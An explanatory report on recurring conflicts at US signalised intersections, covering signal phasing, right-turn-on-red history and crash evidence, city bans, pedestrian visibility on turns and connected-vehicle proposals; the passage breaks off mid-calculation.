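# Recurring conflicts at signalised intersections and the connected-vehicle systems meant to prevent them

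## What a signal tells a driver and what it leaves out

A signalised intersection is a road junction where traffic lights assign the right of way so that people whose paths cross take turns. The lights do not separate all conflicting movements. Under an ordinary green light, a driver may turn right through a crosswalk while pedestrians on it have a WALK signal, or turn left through gaps in oncoming traffic that also has a green. In most of the United States, a driver may also turn right on red after stopping. When a green ends, drivers close to the line must quickly choose whether to brake or go through. Drivers make all these decisions without some of the relevant information, and the decisions repeatedly lead to the same kinds of crash. Engineers have proposed supplying some of that information by radio, from the intersection or from other vehicles, and several American cities have tried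 such systems on public roads.

American traffic keeps to the right. In countries that drive on the left, such as Britain, Japan and Australia, the same conflicts occur in mirror image, and some rules differ.

### How much of the crash problem sits at signals

The broadest count is *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, released in August 2025 by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety agency. It covers 10.9 million vehicles in police-reported crashes. Half of them were in crashes at or related to an intersection, and a quarter of all the vehicles were in such crashes where a traffic signal controlled the junction. Among vehicles in fatal crashes, the shares fall to 30 and 12 percent. Measured by crashes instead of vehicles, the shares are probably somewhat lower, because a collision at a junction usually involves two vehicles, while a car leaving a country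 road involves only one.

According to a table in the Federal Highway Administration's *About Intersection Safety*, 42,514 people died on US roads in 2022. Of these, 12,036 died in crashes involving an intersection, including 4,204 at signalised intersections, or about 10 percent of all road deaths. Those killed at signalised intersections included 983 pedestrians and 182 cyclists. The table includes crashes at driveways, so its intersection counts are slightly high. Deaths at signalised intersections rose by a quarter between 2018 and 2022, while all road deaths rose by 15 percent.

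Total traffic deaths have fallen since then. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives 39,254 for 2024, and *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025*, an article in the trucking trade magazine CCJ, reports the agency's early estimate of 36,640 for 2025. If signalised intersections still accounted for a tenth of the total, roughly 3,600 people died at them in 2025.

In South Carolina, 2 percent of intersections have signals, but 37 percent of fatal and serious-injury intersection crashes happen at them, according to the state's transportation department (SCDOT). Most of that gap must be due to heavier traffic, since highway departments put signals at the busiest junctions.

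Of the 4,204 deaths in FHWA's table, 1,272, or 30 percent, were in crashes that involved red-light running. Michigan Traffic Crash Facts' *Red-Light-Running Crashes* gives a similar proportion for crashes of every severity. Police recorded a driver as disregarding the signal in 6,270 of the 24,347 crashes inside signalised intersections in 2023. Most crashes at signals therefore involved no recorded red-light running, though some of the drivers were at fault for other offences, such as failing to yield on a turn.

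### Movements, phases and lights

In a simple example, two streets cross at right angles, with a crosswalk on each of the four legs. A vehicle arriving on any leg may turn left, go straight or turn right, which makes twelve vehicle movements in total. The controller, a computer in a roadside cabinet, runs the lights through a repeating cycle. A signal phase is the part of that cycle that gives the right of way to one movement or a set of compatible movements. According to FHWA, a cycle usually has two to eight phases, depending on how complicated the junction is.

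In a simple two-phase arrangement, north–south traffic has green while east–west traffic has red, and then they swap. But drivers turning left from the north or south cross the path of oncoming traffic that also has green. In this permissive turn, the driver may go on green but must yield to oncoming traffic and pedestrians. In a protected turn, usually made under a green arrow, the signal holds every conflicting movement at red. This adds delay, since everyone else waits while the arrow shows.

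Many signals protect a left turn for only part of the cycle. PennDOT's *Traffic Signal Phasing Examples*, a set of 2026 templates from Pennsylvania's transportation department, starts with a two-phase signal at which every turn is permissive. It also includes layouts where a left turn is protected for part of the cycle and permissive for the rest, with a flashing yellow arrow for the permissive part. The same driver in the same lane can therefore have an exclusive right to turn at one moment and have to yield half a minute later.

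Pedestrians normally have WALK while traffic parallel to them has green. When northbound cars have green, people walking north or south have WALK, including those on the crosswalk that spans the east leg. A northbound driver who turns right must drive across that crosswalk. A flashing upraised hand follows WALK, during what the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the federal rulebook for signs and signals, calls the pedestrian change interval. People already on the crosswalk may finish crossing, but nobody else should start. Some cities depart from this pattern, for instance by giving pedestrians WALK a few seconds before cars get green.

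The yellow light shows between green and red for a period called the yellow change interval, generally three to six seconds. According to University of Idaho's *Intergreen Time*, a teaching page for traffic engineers, the yellow should give drivers who are far enough back time to brake comfortably, and drivers who are too close to stop time to get through. Engineers calculate how long this takes from speed, reaction time and braking. A red clearance interval often follows, when every approach briefly faces red so that the intersection can empty.

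American signals don't warn drivers that a green is coming. The manual's *Part 4F, Steady Stop and Go Operation of Traffic Control Signals* forbids a yellow between red and green, whereas British and German signals show red and yellow together before green.

Signal timing can be fixed or actuated. A fixed-time signal repeats phases of the same length, at least for a given part of the day, so a regular commuter can learn them. An actuated signal adjusts its phase lengths to the traffic picked up by detectors, such as wire loops in the pavement or cameras. It can extend the green for a late car and may skip a phase when nobody is waiting. This saves time for almost everyone, but it means nobody can look up beforehand when a green will end.

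### Conflicts and crashes

Road engineers use "conflict" for several things. FHWA calls the places where paths separate, cross or join conflict points, and every intersection has them even when there is no traffic. In *Making intersections safer with I2V communication* (I2V stands for infrastructure-to-vehicle), Grembek, Kurzhanskiy and colleagues (2019) expand these points into areas. They group all the paths that vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians follow when making the same movement into a guideway, a sort of invisible lane through the open middle of the junction. A conflict zone is the area where two guideways cross. Engineers call the vehicle from whose point of view they analyse a situation the ego vehicle. By their count, an ego vehicle turning right passes through seven conflict zones: two with other vehicles, three with bicycles and two with pedestrians.

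*Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard definition of a conflict, an event that would end in a crash unless someone brakes, swerves or takes other evasive action. If a left-turning car and an oncoming car pass over the same patch of road ten seconds apart, they have shared a conflict zone but have not had a conflict. They have a conflict if the oncoming driver must brake hard to avoid a crash, and they crash if that driver brakes too late.

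Crashes at any one junction are too rare to measure quickly, so researchers often count conflicts instead. For left turns across oncoming traffic, Shetty and colleagues use a ratio of 1,490 conflicts to one collision, taken from earlier fieldwork. This ratio does not apply to pedestrians on a crosswalk or to cars running a red light. A safety measure that halves conflicts also does not necessarily halve crashes, since it may mainly prevent the mild conflicts.

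### Four kinds of missing information

A driver can tell from the lights facing her own approach whether she may go, but often not whether going is safe. Grembek and colleagues attribute this to four gaps.

**Who else has the right of way.** A driver facing a red light can't tell from it which other movements have the right of way. Cross traffic may have green, the oncoming left turn may have an arrow, or every approach may be at red for a second or two. Grembek and colleagues draw four such combinations for a driver waiting to turn right on red, some of which are much safer to turn into than others. A green light is more reassuring for a driver going straight, because traffic going straight across has red. Permissive turns, however, can have green at the same time as movements they conflict with. Grembek and colleagues write that two conflicting movements never have green at the same time,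 but their own analysis of a right turn on green leaves the pedestrians on the parallel crosswalk as an open conflict.

A green light looks the same in its first second as in its last, so drivers have to guess when it will change. They rely on experience, or on the pedestrian countdown if they can see it, though the countdown does not always reach zero when the green ends. Their guesses are less accurate at signals with actuated timing.

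A signal does not show a driver the road users who may be hidden behind a van in the next lane or a queue of cars waiting to turn. Engineers use the term "blind zone" for the hidden part of a guideway from which a road user could reach the conflict zone before the turning vehicle has cleared it. Its length depends on the approaching road user's speed and how long the turn takes. A car at 30 mph covers 44 feet a second, so if the turn takes four seconds, the blind zone can reach 176 feet back from the conflict zone. Shetty and colleagues cite an NHTSA analysis in which "turned with obstructed view" was almost 335 times as likely to be the critical reason for a crash at an intersection as for one elsewhere. Much of that ratio arises because drivers seldom turn anywhere other than at intersections, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

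A driver cannot tell from a signal who will disobey it. A driver could know the state of every light, have a clear view in all directions, and still meet a car that runs a red light or a pedestrian who crosses against the signal.

Some of these gaps are much harder to close than others. The controller already has the state of the lights and needs a transmitter to share it. It also has the time of the next change if the timing is fixed, but with an actuated signal that time has to be estimated from past cycles and current traffic. Detecting a concealed cyclist requires sensors that cover the right stretch of road. Rule-breaking is the hardest, because a useful warning has to come before the offence, so the system has to predict that an approaching car will not stop.

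### Go or wait

A driver who lacks this information can either proceed at normal speed and risk that somebody is there, or slow down or wait and lose time if nobody is. Waiting for a better phase can mean a long delay, because a full signal cycle may last two minutes.

Rough arithmetic shows why drivers so often turn left on a permissive green when they can't see the far oncoming lane. Suppose that in one such turn out of 100 (an invented figure), the hidden lane contains a car close enough to cause a conflict. At 1,490 conflicts per collision, one turn in 149,000 would end in a crash. A driver who makes two of these turns a day would average one crash in about 200 years, so her own experience suggests that turning is safe. A city where drivers make 20,000 of them a day would average nearly one crash a week.

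If every driver waited ten extra seconds, and this prevented the crash, the total delay over 149,000 turns would be about 410 hours for each crash avoided. If drivers knew which turns had a car in the hidden lane, only 1,490 drivers would need to wait, and the delay would be about four hours. Real detectors miss things and raise false alarms, so the gain in practice would be smaller. The basic case for sending information to vehicles is that it reduces both risk and delay, while most other safety measures at a junction reduce one by increasing the other.

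Connected vehicles, which exchange radio messages with other vehicles or with the roadside, could receive such information. *ITS for Safe Intersections*, a briefing from the U.S. Department of Transportation, also includes links to other road users, such as pedestrians, in its definition. An automated vehicle drives itself, but it is not connected if it relies only on its own cameras, radar and maps. An ordinary car with a human driver is connected if it has a radio unit. At signals, connected vehicles rely mainly on two roadside broadcasts. A SPaT (signal phase and timing) message gives the current light for every approach and an estimate of when it will change. A MAP message gives the intersection's lane layout, so that a vehicle can match the right light to its own lane.

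### Six recurring scenarios

*The Disengagement Dilemma of Automated Vehicles*, a 2017 conference paper by Aditya Medury and colleagues, collects intersection situations where this choice between going and waiting leads to errors. Grembek and colleagues, an overlapping group at the University of California, Berkeley, list six of them. The right-hand column below sorts these six by the four gaps.

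| Scenario | What goes wrong | What the driver does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Right turn on red, with a poor view | The driver cannot work out whether opposing traffic has the right of way | Who else has the right of way; who is out of sight |
| Right turn on green across a crosswalk | The driver needs a couple of seconds to see which way a pedestrian is walking | Who else has the right of way (in part) |
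| Yellow while following another car | The leading car reacts sharply to a yellow that the follower did not expect | When the light will change |
| Left turn on green into a lane that a right-turning car also wants | The left-turning driver does not detect the other car | Who is out of sight |
| Right turn on red beside a car waiting to turn left | The waiting car conceals a pedestrian or cyclist on the crosswalk | Who is out of sight; who else has the right of way |
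| Red-light violator | Another vehicle enters after its light has turned red | Who will break the rules |

Knowing that WALK is showing would help a driver turning right on green a little. Her main difficulty, however, is judging what another person intends to do, and no signal controller has that information.

Grembek and colleagues don't report how often any of the six scenarios on the list occurs. They illustrate five of them at one intersection and take the sixth, the red-light violator, from a camera at another. NHTSA's typology, by contrast, covers 36 crash scenarios and gives each one's share of the national total. One large omission from the list of six is the left turn across the path of an oncoming car going straight, which makes up 5.8 percent of all US crashes, according to Shetty and colleagues. Grembek and colleagues leave it out even though they build much of their paper around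 a crash of exactly that type.

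## Turning right on red

Most American states take their rules for turning right on red from the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model traffic law. *The Effect of Right-Turn-On-Red on Pedestrian and Bicyclist Accidents* (Preusser, Leaf and colleagues, 1981) reprints the relevant clause. The driver must first stop at the stop line, or before the crosswalk if there is no line. She may then enter the intersection "cautiously", yielding to any vehicle already in it or close enough to be an immediate hazard, and to any pedestrian in the intersection or on an adjacent crosswalk. A sign can forbid the turn. The same clause lets drivers turn left on red from one one-way street into another, which is much rarer.

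State laws differ in detail. The model code covers red arrows as well as round red lights, but California's law, quoted in *Right Turn on Red* (Appleyard, Pande and colleagues, 2024), gives permission only to drivers facing a round red light.

A driver turning right on an ordinary green light follows the same path as one turning on red, but she need not stop first, and the cross street has a red light. She mainly has to yield to people on the crosswalk of the street she is entering. On a green arrow, the signal also holds those pedestrians back, so the turn is protected. On red, she must yield to everyone else who is moving lawfully through the junction.

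### How the turn became legal nationwide

New York City allowed right turns on red from 1924 until 1937, the year California began allowing them, according to Preusser and colleagues. Two versions of the rule then coexisted for decades. The "Western" rule let drivers turn on red unless a sign forbade it, while the "Eastern" rule let them turn only where a sign permitted it.

The fuel shortages of the 1970s led states across the country to adopt the Western rule. *Safety Impact of Permitting Right-Turn-On-Red* (Compton and Milton, 1994), a NHTSA report to Congress, traces the change to the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of December 1975. States that wanted federal aid for energy conservation had to permit the turn as far as was practicable and safe. By January 1980 every state had done so, though New York City kept its ban.

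Washington, D.C., was among the last places to allow right turns on red. According to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans push to lift DC's 'right turn on red' ban* (2026), Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas, who disliked waiting at red lights on his way to the Capitol, got Congress to withhold energy funds from the city. The city complied in 1979 and spent $250,000 on "No Turn on Red" signs for 3,100 traffic lights.

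Turning right on red saved drivers time, but the amount varied by area. Preusser and colleagues cite a 1976 study for the Federal Highway Administration in which the average saving was 4.6 seconds per right-turning vehicle, or 30 percent of its delay at the signal. The saving was 7.7 seconds in rural areas but only 1.3 seconds in central business districts, which have the most pedestrians.

The United States is one of the few major countries that generally allow right turns on red, according to the CBS News article *U.S. cities consider banning "right on red" laws*. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive notes that the European Union largely prohibits them.

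### Seven conflict zones behind one red light

Grembek and colleagues work through a right turn at a standard four-leg intersection. The ego vehicle comes from the south and will turn east. A car waiting beside it in the left-turn lane blocks the driver's view to the left. The driver's path crosses seven conflict zones, and the table gives the state of each after she has looked at her own light and then around.

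| Road user whose path crosses hers | Turning on red | Turning on green |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist beside her, also turning right | In view | In view |
| Pedestrian on the near (south) crosswalk | Hidden | Signal says wait |
| Car from the left, going straight | Hidden | Signal says wait |
| Cyclist from the left, going straight | Hidden | Signal says wait |
| Oncoming cyclist turning left | In view | In view |
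| Oncoming car turning left | In view | In view |
| Pedestrian on the far (east) crosswalk | Signal says wait | In view |

The northbound driver can use her red light to rule out a conflict in only one of the seven zones, the east crosswalk. In this simplified intersection, pedestrians there get WALK when northbound cars get green, so they must wait while she has red. She can check three more zones by looking ahead and to her right to see whether a cyclist is beside her and whether anyone is coming from the opposite side to turn left. If anyone is there, she yields.

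The waiting car blocks her view of the remaining three zones. A car or cyclist may be approaching from the left, and a pedestrian may be stepping off the left-hand kerb onto the crosswalk in front of her.

Whether any of them has permission to move depends on lights she cannot see. Grembek and colleagues find four signal configurations that would all show her the same red:

- In two of them, traffic from the left has green. The car, the cyclist and the pedestrian can all move, so all three conflicts stay open.
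- In another, only the pedestrian can move, which leaves one conflict. This requires a crosswalk signal that runs separately from the eastbound cars.
- In the last, none of the three can move. She can complete the turn once the road users she can see are out of her way.

A connected vehicle could tell these cases apart from the SPaT message, which an equipped intersection sends ten times a second.

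The message also estimates when her own light will change, which matters because the turn is much simpler on green. The cross street then has red, which holds back the three road users she cannot see, and the other four are in view. The car beside her still blocks as much of her view, but nobody hidden behind it is allowed to enter her path. Waiting for green takes up to two minutes and resolves every conflict in the example without any sensor.

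The analysis assumes that everyone obeys the signals. It also assumes that pedestrians and the cars beside them get their signals at the same time, which Grembek and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Where a city gives pedestrians a head start, people on the far crosswalk have WALK for several seconds while the driver still has red, so she cannot rule out even that one zone. A slow walker still crossing from the previous phase creates the same problem.

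### Calculating the blind zone

Suppose the cross street has green and she still wants to turn on red. She now needs to know how long the blind zone on each hidden path is. (At this step the paper once has "RTOG", its abbreviation for a right turn on green, where it means the turn on red.)

Grembek and colleagues start from τ, the time the ego vehicle needs to get through the furthest conflict zone. For a road user moving at a steady speed, the blind zone's length is that speed times τ.

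They give no figures for this turn, so the following ones are illustrative. Say the car must travel 50 feet from a standstill before its rear bumper is clear, and accelerates at 4 feet per second squared. Then τ = √(2 × 50 ÷ 4) = 5 seconds, and the blind zones are:

- 257 feet for a car at 35 mph (51.3 feet per second)
- 88 feet for a cyclist at 12 mph (17.6 feet per second)
- 17.5 feet for a pedestrian walking at 3.5 feet per second

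The blind zone for pedestrians is about a lane and a half wide, and the car waiting to turn left hides most of it. This estimate is conservative because the car turning right clears the near crosswalk before it clears the last zone. But if its driver hesitates for one more second, the blind zone for cross traffic grows by another 51 feet.

In the proposed system, roadside sensors monitor these stretches, and the intersection sends a message when the stretches are empty. A vehicle that receives no message waits for green, so a failed transmitter would delay the driver but would not lead her to turn into someone's path.

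Without such a system, drivers usually creep forward until they can see cross traffic past the car beside them. This puts the front of their own car on the near crosswalk, where the hidden pedestrian may be walking.

Automated vehicles can avoid the problem by waiting for a green light. Grembek and colleagues wrote in 2019 that many were programmed never to turn right on red, citing reports from 2016 and 2017 about the test vehicles of that time.

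### Looking left and rolling through

A blocked view explains only a minority of the crashes with pedestrians. Preusser and colleagues analysed more than 1,000 police reports of drivers who hit a pedestrian or cyclist while turning right on red. In these crashes, 67 percent of the pedestrians and 75 percent of the cyclists came from the driver's right. A car in the left-turn lane hides people coming from the left, who made up at most a third of the pedestrians. Most of the others would have been visible to a driver who looked to the right.

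Drivers in these reports often said they had been looking left for a gap in traffic and never saw the person they hit. Drivers look left because the cross traffic that could hit them comes from that side, often fast. A gap lasts only a few seconds, and a driver who finds one tends to pull away while still looking left. Pedestrians often said they had seen the car stopped at the light and assumed it would stay there. Most of the cyclists who came from the right were riding in the road against the traffic, so they appeared where drivers don't expect a vehicle.

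Many drivers don't stop before turning right on red. Appleyard and colleagues cite a 2008 Florida study in which 70 percent of drivers did not stop at the line before turning. Part of the reason is probably that at many corners a driver at the stop line can't see far enough along the cross street to judge a gap, and would have to stop again further forward. Habit must matter too, since most rolling turns end without incident. But a driver who rolls through has less time to look both ways, and a pedestrian can't tell whether the driver intends to stop.

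### The crash evidence

The strongest evidence comes from the 1970s, when states changed their laws on known dates. Preusser and colleagues compared police records from the months before and after the Western rule took effect in New York (outside New York City), Ohio, Wisconsin and New Orleans. They counted every pedestrian or cyclist hit by a right-turning vehicle at a signal, whatever the colour of the light, so that a shift of crashes from green to red would not look like an increase.

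Pedestrian crashes of this kind rose by 43 to 107 percent, depending on the place, and cyclist crashes by 72 to 123 percent. Coincidence is an unlikely explanation, because the increases began when the law changed, on three different dates, and crashes involving other manoeuvres at signals did not rise comparably.

In *Adoption of right turn on red*, Zador, Moshman and Marcus (1982) compared six states that changed their laws to allow the turn with three that did not. They found that crashes between right-turning vehicles and pedestrians rose by 57 percent, and by 79 percent in urban areas. For elderly pedestrians the increase was 110 percent.

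Compton and Milton examined how many crashes involved right turns on red once every state allowed the turn. Police in Indiana, Maryland and Missouri (1989 to 1992) and Illinois (1989 to 1991) coded 1,725 crashes this way, or 0.05 percent of 3.3 million. Of these, 558 caused injuries and four were fatal. All four fatal crashes and 352 of the injury crashes involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

The national data allow only an upper limit on the number of fatal crashes involving a right turn on red. The federal database of fatal crashes recorded whether turning on red was legal at the site, but not what colour the light was. From 1982 to 1992 it recorded 926 fatal right-turn crashes at intersections where turning on red was legal, about 84 a year, and an unknown share of those happened on green. Smart Cities Dive and Appleyard and colleagues both give 84 as the total for the whole period, which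 understates the limit by a factor of eleven.

Some newer figures also mix right turns on red with right turns on green. In January 2025 the Mineta Transportation Institute, in *Safer Intersections* (2025), publicised the study by Appleyard and colleagues with a count of more than 39,000 collisions and 217 deaths in California between 2011 and 2022. That count covers all right-turn collisions at signalised intersections, whether the light was red or green. The study also gives a separate count of 3,215 collisions, with 15 deaths, that police attributed to a failure to yield when turning on red.

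The smaller count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases where the officer cited a different offence or found the driver blameless. Still, it is close to the figure from the National Motorists Association, a drivers' lobby that opposes bans on turning right on red. The association examined California crashes from 2011 to 2019 and, according to CBS News, found about one pedestrian death and less than one cyclist death every two years from these turns. Of the 15 deaths in the Mineta study, ten were pedestrians or cyclists, a little under one a year.

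In autumn 2021, San Francisco's transportation agency (SFMTA) put up "No Turn on Red" signs at more than 50 intersections in the Tenderloin, a dense downtown neighbourhood. Its *Tenderloin No Turn on Red Evaluation* covers three of them and one comparison site. After the signs went up, 92 percent of drivers complied, and the number of vehicles blocking or edging into the crosswalk on red fell by more than 70 percent.

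Close calls between vehicles and pedestrians fell from five to one. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors later cited this as an 80 percent decrease, but six events are too few to support a percentage. Even if the signs had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five, assuming equal observation periods. The result for blocked crosswalks is more convincing and is directly relevant to the creeping described above.

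A study of 74 intersections in Washington, D.C., found that the number of drivers who failed to yield to pedestrians fell 92 percent after signs banning right turns on red went up, according to Smart Cities Dive. Some of that drop is automatic, because a driver who waits behind the line has no one to yield to.

### A large increase in a small number

Opponents of bans quote the 0.05 percent, and supporters quote the 43 to 107 percent. Both can be right. In the pooled data for the three states in Preusser and colleagues' study, 14.7 of every 1,000 pedestrian crashes involved a vehicle turning right at a signal before the law changed, and 22.8 did afterwards. That is a 55 percent increase, but only about eight more crashes per 1,000, because most pedestrian crashes don't involve a right turn at a signal.

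The same figures indicate that a ban would move some crashes from red to green rather than prevent them. More than half of the right-turn crashes after the change happened on red, so at most 11.4 per 1,000 can have happened on green, down from nearly 14.7. Some crashes had evidently moved from green to red, presumably because drivers who turned on red no longer waited to turn on green. In the Tenderloin, encounters between vehicles and pedestrians became more frequent after the signs went up, as SFMTA had expected, and drivers turning on green yielded no more often than before.

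The share of crashes involving turns on red depends on which crashes are counted. Appleyard and colleagues estimate that these turns account for about 5 to 15 percent of pedestrian crashes at signalised intersections. In San Francisco, they account for less than 1 percent of all injury crashes, but 20 percent of injury crashes in which a driver turning at a signal hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Turns on red are therefore a minor concern for a state trying to reduce total road deaths, but a larger one for a city trying to make its downtown crosswalks safe.

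Appleyard and colleagues cite a Utah study in which intersections with a ban on turning right on red had 37 percent fewer pedestrian crashes than expected. If turns on red cause at most 15 percent of such crashes, banning them can't prevent 37 percent, so the intersections with bans must have differed in other ways too.

Deaths are rare because the cars are moving slowly. California had ten pedestrian and cyclist deaths in twelve years, which scales by population to about seven a year nationwide. In the four states that Compton and Milton examined, turns on red accounted for 0.18 percent of fatal pedestrian and cyclist crashes. Applied to the 7,318 pedestrians killed in 2023, that share gives about 13. Both estimates rely on police coding, which safety advocates quoted by CBS News consider unreliable. Vehicles have also changed since 1994. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway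 Safety, the odds of a fatal right-turn crash with a pedestrian are 89 percent higher for pickups than for cars, and 63 percent higher for SUVs. Even if the true figure were three times as high as these estimates, turns on red would account for a small share of pedestrian deaths.

### The argument over bans

Supporters of bans therefore have a stronger argument if they focus on injuries and everyday use of the street rather than deaths. A car stopped across a crosswalk forces people to walk around it, sometimes into moving traffic, which is hardest for children, older people and people with disabilities. Appleyard and colleagues add that the original reason for allowing the turn has weakened, because engines are cleaner and electric cars burn no fuel while they wait. Stopping and starting several times while looking for a gap may even produce more emissions than waiting for green.

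Eric Dumbaugh, a planning professor at Florida Atlantic University, told Smart Cities Dive that a blanket ban on turning right on red would prevent few deaths and could turn drivers against measures that would prevent more. Other critics quoted by CBS News expect a ban to slow buses and deliveries and to lead to fines mainly for poorer people who have to drive to work.

Much of this disagreement is about blanket bans, and the case for downtown bans is much stronger. On the 1976 figures, a driver who makes two right turns a day at signals would lose about 16 minutes a year if a ban covered only central business districts. In a rural area, the same driver would lose more than an hour and a half a year, usually with nobody on the crosswalk. Appleyard and colleagues want states to let each city choose its own default, but to require any city with a blanket ban to give pedestrians a head start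 at its signals, because drivers who can't turn on red will turn on green instead.

Washington, D.C. has gone furthest on paper. The D.C. Council's *Safer Streets Amendment Act of 2022* (2022) forbids turns on red throughout the city, except where its transportation department allows them, and the ban took effect in January 2025. The law called for $385,000 worth of signs at the city's borders, but they went unfunded, according to FOX 5 DC's *DC bans right turns at red lights in 2025*. The department's director said the city would enforce the ban at only about half of its 1,600 intersections. Washingtonian's *DC's Kinda-Sorta Ban of Right Turns on Red Begins January 1* (2024) reported that there was no map of those intersections.

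The department had opposed a citywide default from the start. It expected low compliance at intersections without signs because many drivers in Washington come from places that allow the turn, the Washington Examiner reported in *DC's right-on-red ban does not have funds to be enforced*. In September 2025, Streetsblog USA's *Republicans target D.C. traffic cameras and right on red ban* still called the ban "loosely enforced".

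Congress may overturn the city's ban on turning right on red. In March 2026 the House Oversight Committee voted 21 to 19 for a bill that would stop the city from prohibiting the turn. The bill's sponsor says he wants to restore "driving autonomy". The full Congress had not passed the bill by May. Half a century ago, Congress pressed the city to allow the turn to save fuel.

Other cities have mostly restricted the turn in particular districts. Atlanta's restrictions around downtown and Midtown were in force by June 2026, ahead of the World Cup (King, *Atlanta turn ban*, 2026), but some drivers ignored the signs (WSB-TV, *City hopes new 'No Turn on Red' signs will help lower number*, 2026). In 2023 Seattle began banning the turn by default wherever it installs a new signal. San Francisco had restrictions at about 9 percent of its signals that year, and SFMTA has since proposed adding some 200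 downtown intersections in its *No Turn on Red Downtown Expansion Project*. A citywide ban there would need a sign on every approach to more than 1,300 signals, because California law permits the turn wherever no sign forbids it.

A Nashville council member withdrew a bill for a wider ban on turning right on red after talks with the transportation department (Akers, *Right on red bill withdrawn; NDOT to implement ban at select intersections*). The department will instead test bans at 59 intersections (Mazel, 2026, *The Ongoing Conversation About Turning Right on Red*).

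The traffic board of Alexandria, Virginia, voted in October 2026 to ban right turns on red at all of the roughly 100 signalised intersections in and around its Old Town, about half of which already had some restriction. Belmore (2026), in *Board bans right turns on red across Old Town*, reported the crash figures the city used to support the ban. Of 73 pedestrian crashes, nine involved a right turn on red and 41 involved a left turn on green.

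## Turning on green across people on the crosswalk

In Alexandria's crash figures, drivers turning left on green hit more than four times as many pedestrians as drivers turning right on red. An ordinary green permits drivers to turn, but the pedestrians on the crosswalk they turn across usually have a signal to walk at the same time.

A northbound driver crosses the east crosswalk when she turns right and the west crosswalk when she turns left. At a two-phase signal, pedestrians on both crosswalks have WALK during her green, so avoiding a conflict depends on her yielding.

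Engineers accept this conflict because it adds little delay. Walking across a 60-foot street takes about 17 seconds at 3.5 feet per second. When people cross during a green that parallel traffic needs anyway, only turning drivers have to wait, whereas giving pedestrians those seconds to themselves would stop every vehicle at the intersection.

### Right turns and left turns

A driver turning right reaches the crosswalk within a couple of car lengths, on a tight curve that keeps her speed down. People stepping off the corner she is rounding enter her path almost at once. A driver turning left on a permissive green must find a gap in oncoming traffic and accelerate across the opposing lanes before she reaches the crosswalk, so she has good reason to watch the oncoming cars until late in the turn. If she then has to stop for a pedestrian, she may be stopped in the path of those cars.

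Studies disagree about whether left-turning or right-turning vehicles hit more pedestrians. *Right-Turn Safety for Walking/Bicycling* (Singleton, Mekker and colleagues, 2023), a study for Utah's transportation department, found that right-turning vehicles were involved in 37 percent of 2,742 pedestrian crashes at the state's signals. *Multi-Method Investigation of Pedestrian Safety Impacts of Right-Turn Lanes* (Craig and Morris, 2025) found that right-turn crashes were less frequent than left-turn crashes in Minnesota.

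The findings agree more closely that right-turn crashes are less severe. In Utah, 6.4 percent of right-turn pedestrian crashes were fatal or caused serious injury, compared with 17.4 percent of those in which the vehicle was turning left or going straight. The second group includes fast through traffic, but the Minnesota records list left turns separately and still show that right-turn crashes are less severe than left-turn crashes.

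### In view but hard to read

A driver may see a pedestrian clearly and still not know what he will do. Someone standing on a corner could step onto either of two crosswalks, or could be waiting for a bus. Grembek and colleagues use a scenario list that allows a couple of seconds for working out which way a pedestrian is walking. Craig and Morris cite a study in which right-turning vehicles reached the second crosswalk, on the street they were entering, at a median of 4.7 metres per second, or about 10 mph. In two seconds a car at that speed travels more than 9 metres (31 feet), which is most of the turn, so a driver who wants to be sure has to slow down before she knows whether she needs to.

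Walking speed is also hard to judge. In the Utah videos, drivers who turned in front of someone walking towards their corner tended to leave a longer gap than usual, while those who waited for the person to pass left a shorter one. Singleton and colleagues suggest that drivers are unsure when an approaching pedestrian will arrive but can see when the pedestrian has passed.

### Hidden by the car itself

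A pedestrian may also be hidden by a queue in the next lane, oncoming traffic, or the roof pillars of the driver's own vehicle. Recent research has concentrated on the A-pillars, which are on either side of the windscreen. Jagtap and Jermakian (2025), in *Vehicle blind zones and pedestrian safety at intersections*, simulated turns using measurements of what drivers can see from 20 vehicles. Pedestrians were hidden mostly during left turns. Those approaching from the driver's side were hidden for an average of 1.7 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for those from the passenger's side. Slow cars and fast walkers made this worse, presumably because the pillar then moves across the driver's view at about the same rate as the pedestrian.

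Crash records support this. In *Effects of driver direct visibility in passenger vehicles*, Hu and Cicchino (2026) calculated how much of the ground within 18 metres of the left front corner is hidden from the driver by the bodywork in 168 vehicle designs. They matched the results to police reports from seven states and compared crashes in which a car turning left hit a pedestrian with crashes in which the car was going straight.

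The odds that a crash involved a left turn were 75 percent higher when the bodywork hid more than 30 percent of that ground than when it hid 20 percent or less. They were 50 percent higher with a narrow view between the pillars and 35 percent higher with a long stretch of hidden road in front of the bonnet. These figures compare left-turn crashes with crashes while driving straight, so they don't mean 75 percent more crashes per left turn. If poor visibility also causes some of the crashes while driving straight, the figures understate its effect.

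Hu and Cicchino found no significant link for right turns. They offer two reasons in the 2025 preprint of their study: pedestrians are rarely behind a pillar during a right turn, and many right-turning drivers look left for traffic, so they miss people in plain view.

The main figures apply to a man of average height. For a short woman sitting well forward, the bodywork hid an average of 33 percent of the ground on the driver's side, compared with 27 percent for the man. Most of the vehicles were older models, and newer ones may be worse. IIHS, the insurers' research institute that carried out both studies, reports that forward visibility within 10 metres fell by as much as 58 percent in three popular SUVs between 1997 and 2023.

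### When neither braking nor accelerating works

Shetty and colleagues calculate how likely a conflict is when a car detects a pedestrian late. Their example uses an automated car, but the calculation applies to any car. The car is turning left at 15 mph (6.71 metres per second) while oncoming traffic hides the crosswalk, and it first detects the pedestrian 4 metres before the conflict zone. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it would need 5.6 metres to stop. Since it cannot stop before the conflict zone, it can only speed up and pass ahead of the pedestrian, or brake and arrive after the pedestrian has left.

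1. If the car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, it covers the distance in *t* seconds, where 4 = 6.71*t* + 1.5*t*². This gives 0.53 seconds.
2. If it brakes, 4 = 6.71*t* − 2*t*², which gives 0.78 seconds. It is then still moving at about 8 mph.
3. The car is 2 metres wide and the pedestrian walks at 2 metres per second, so he spends one second in its path: half a second before he reaches the middle and half a second after.
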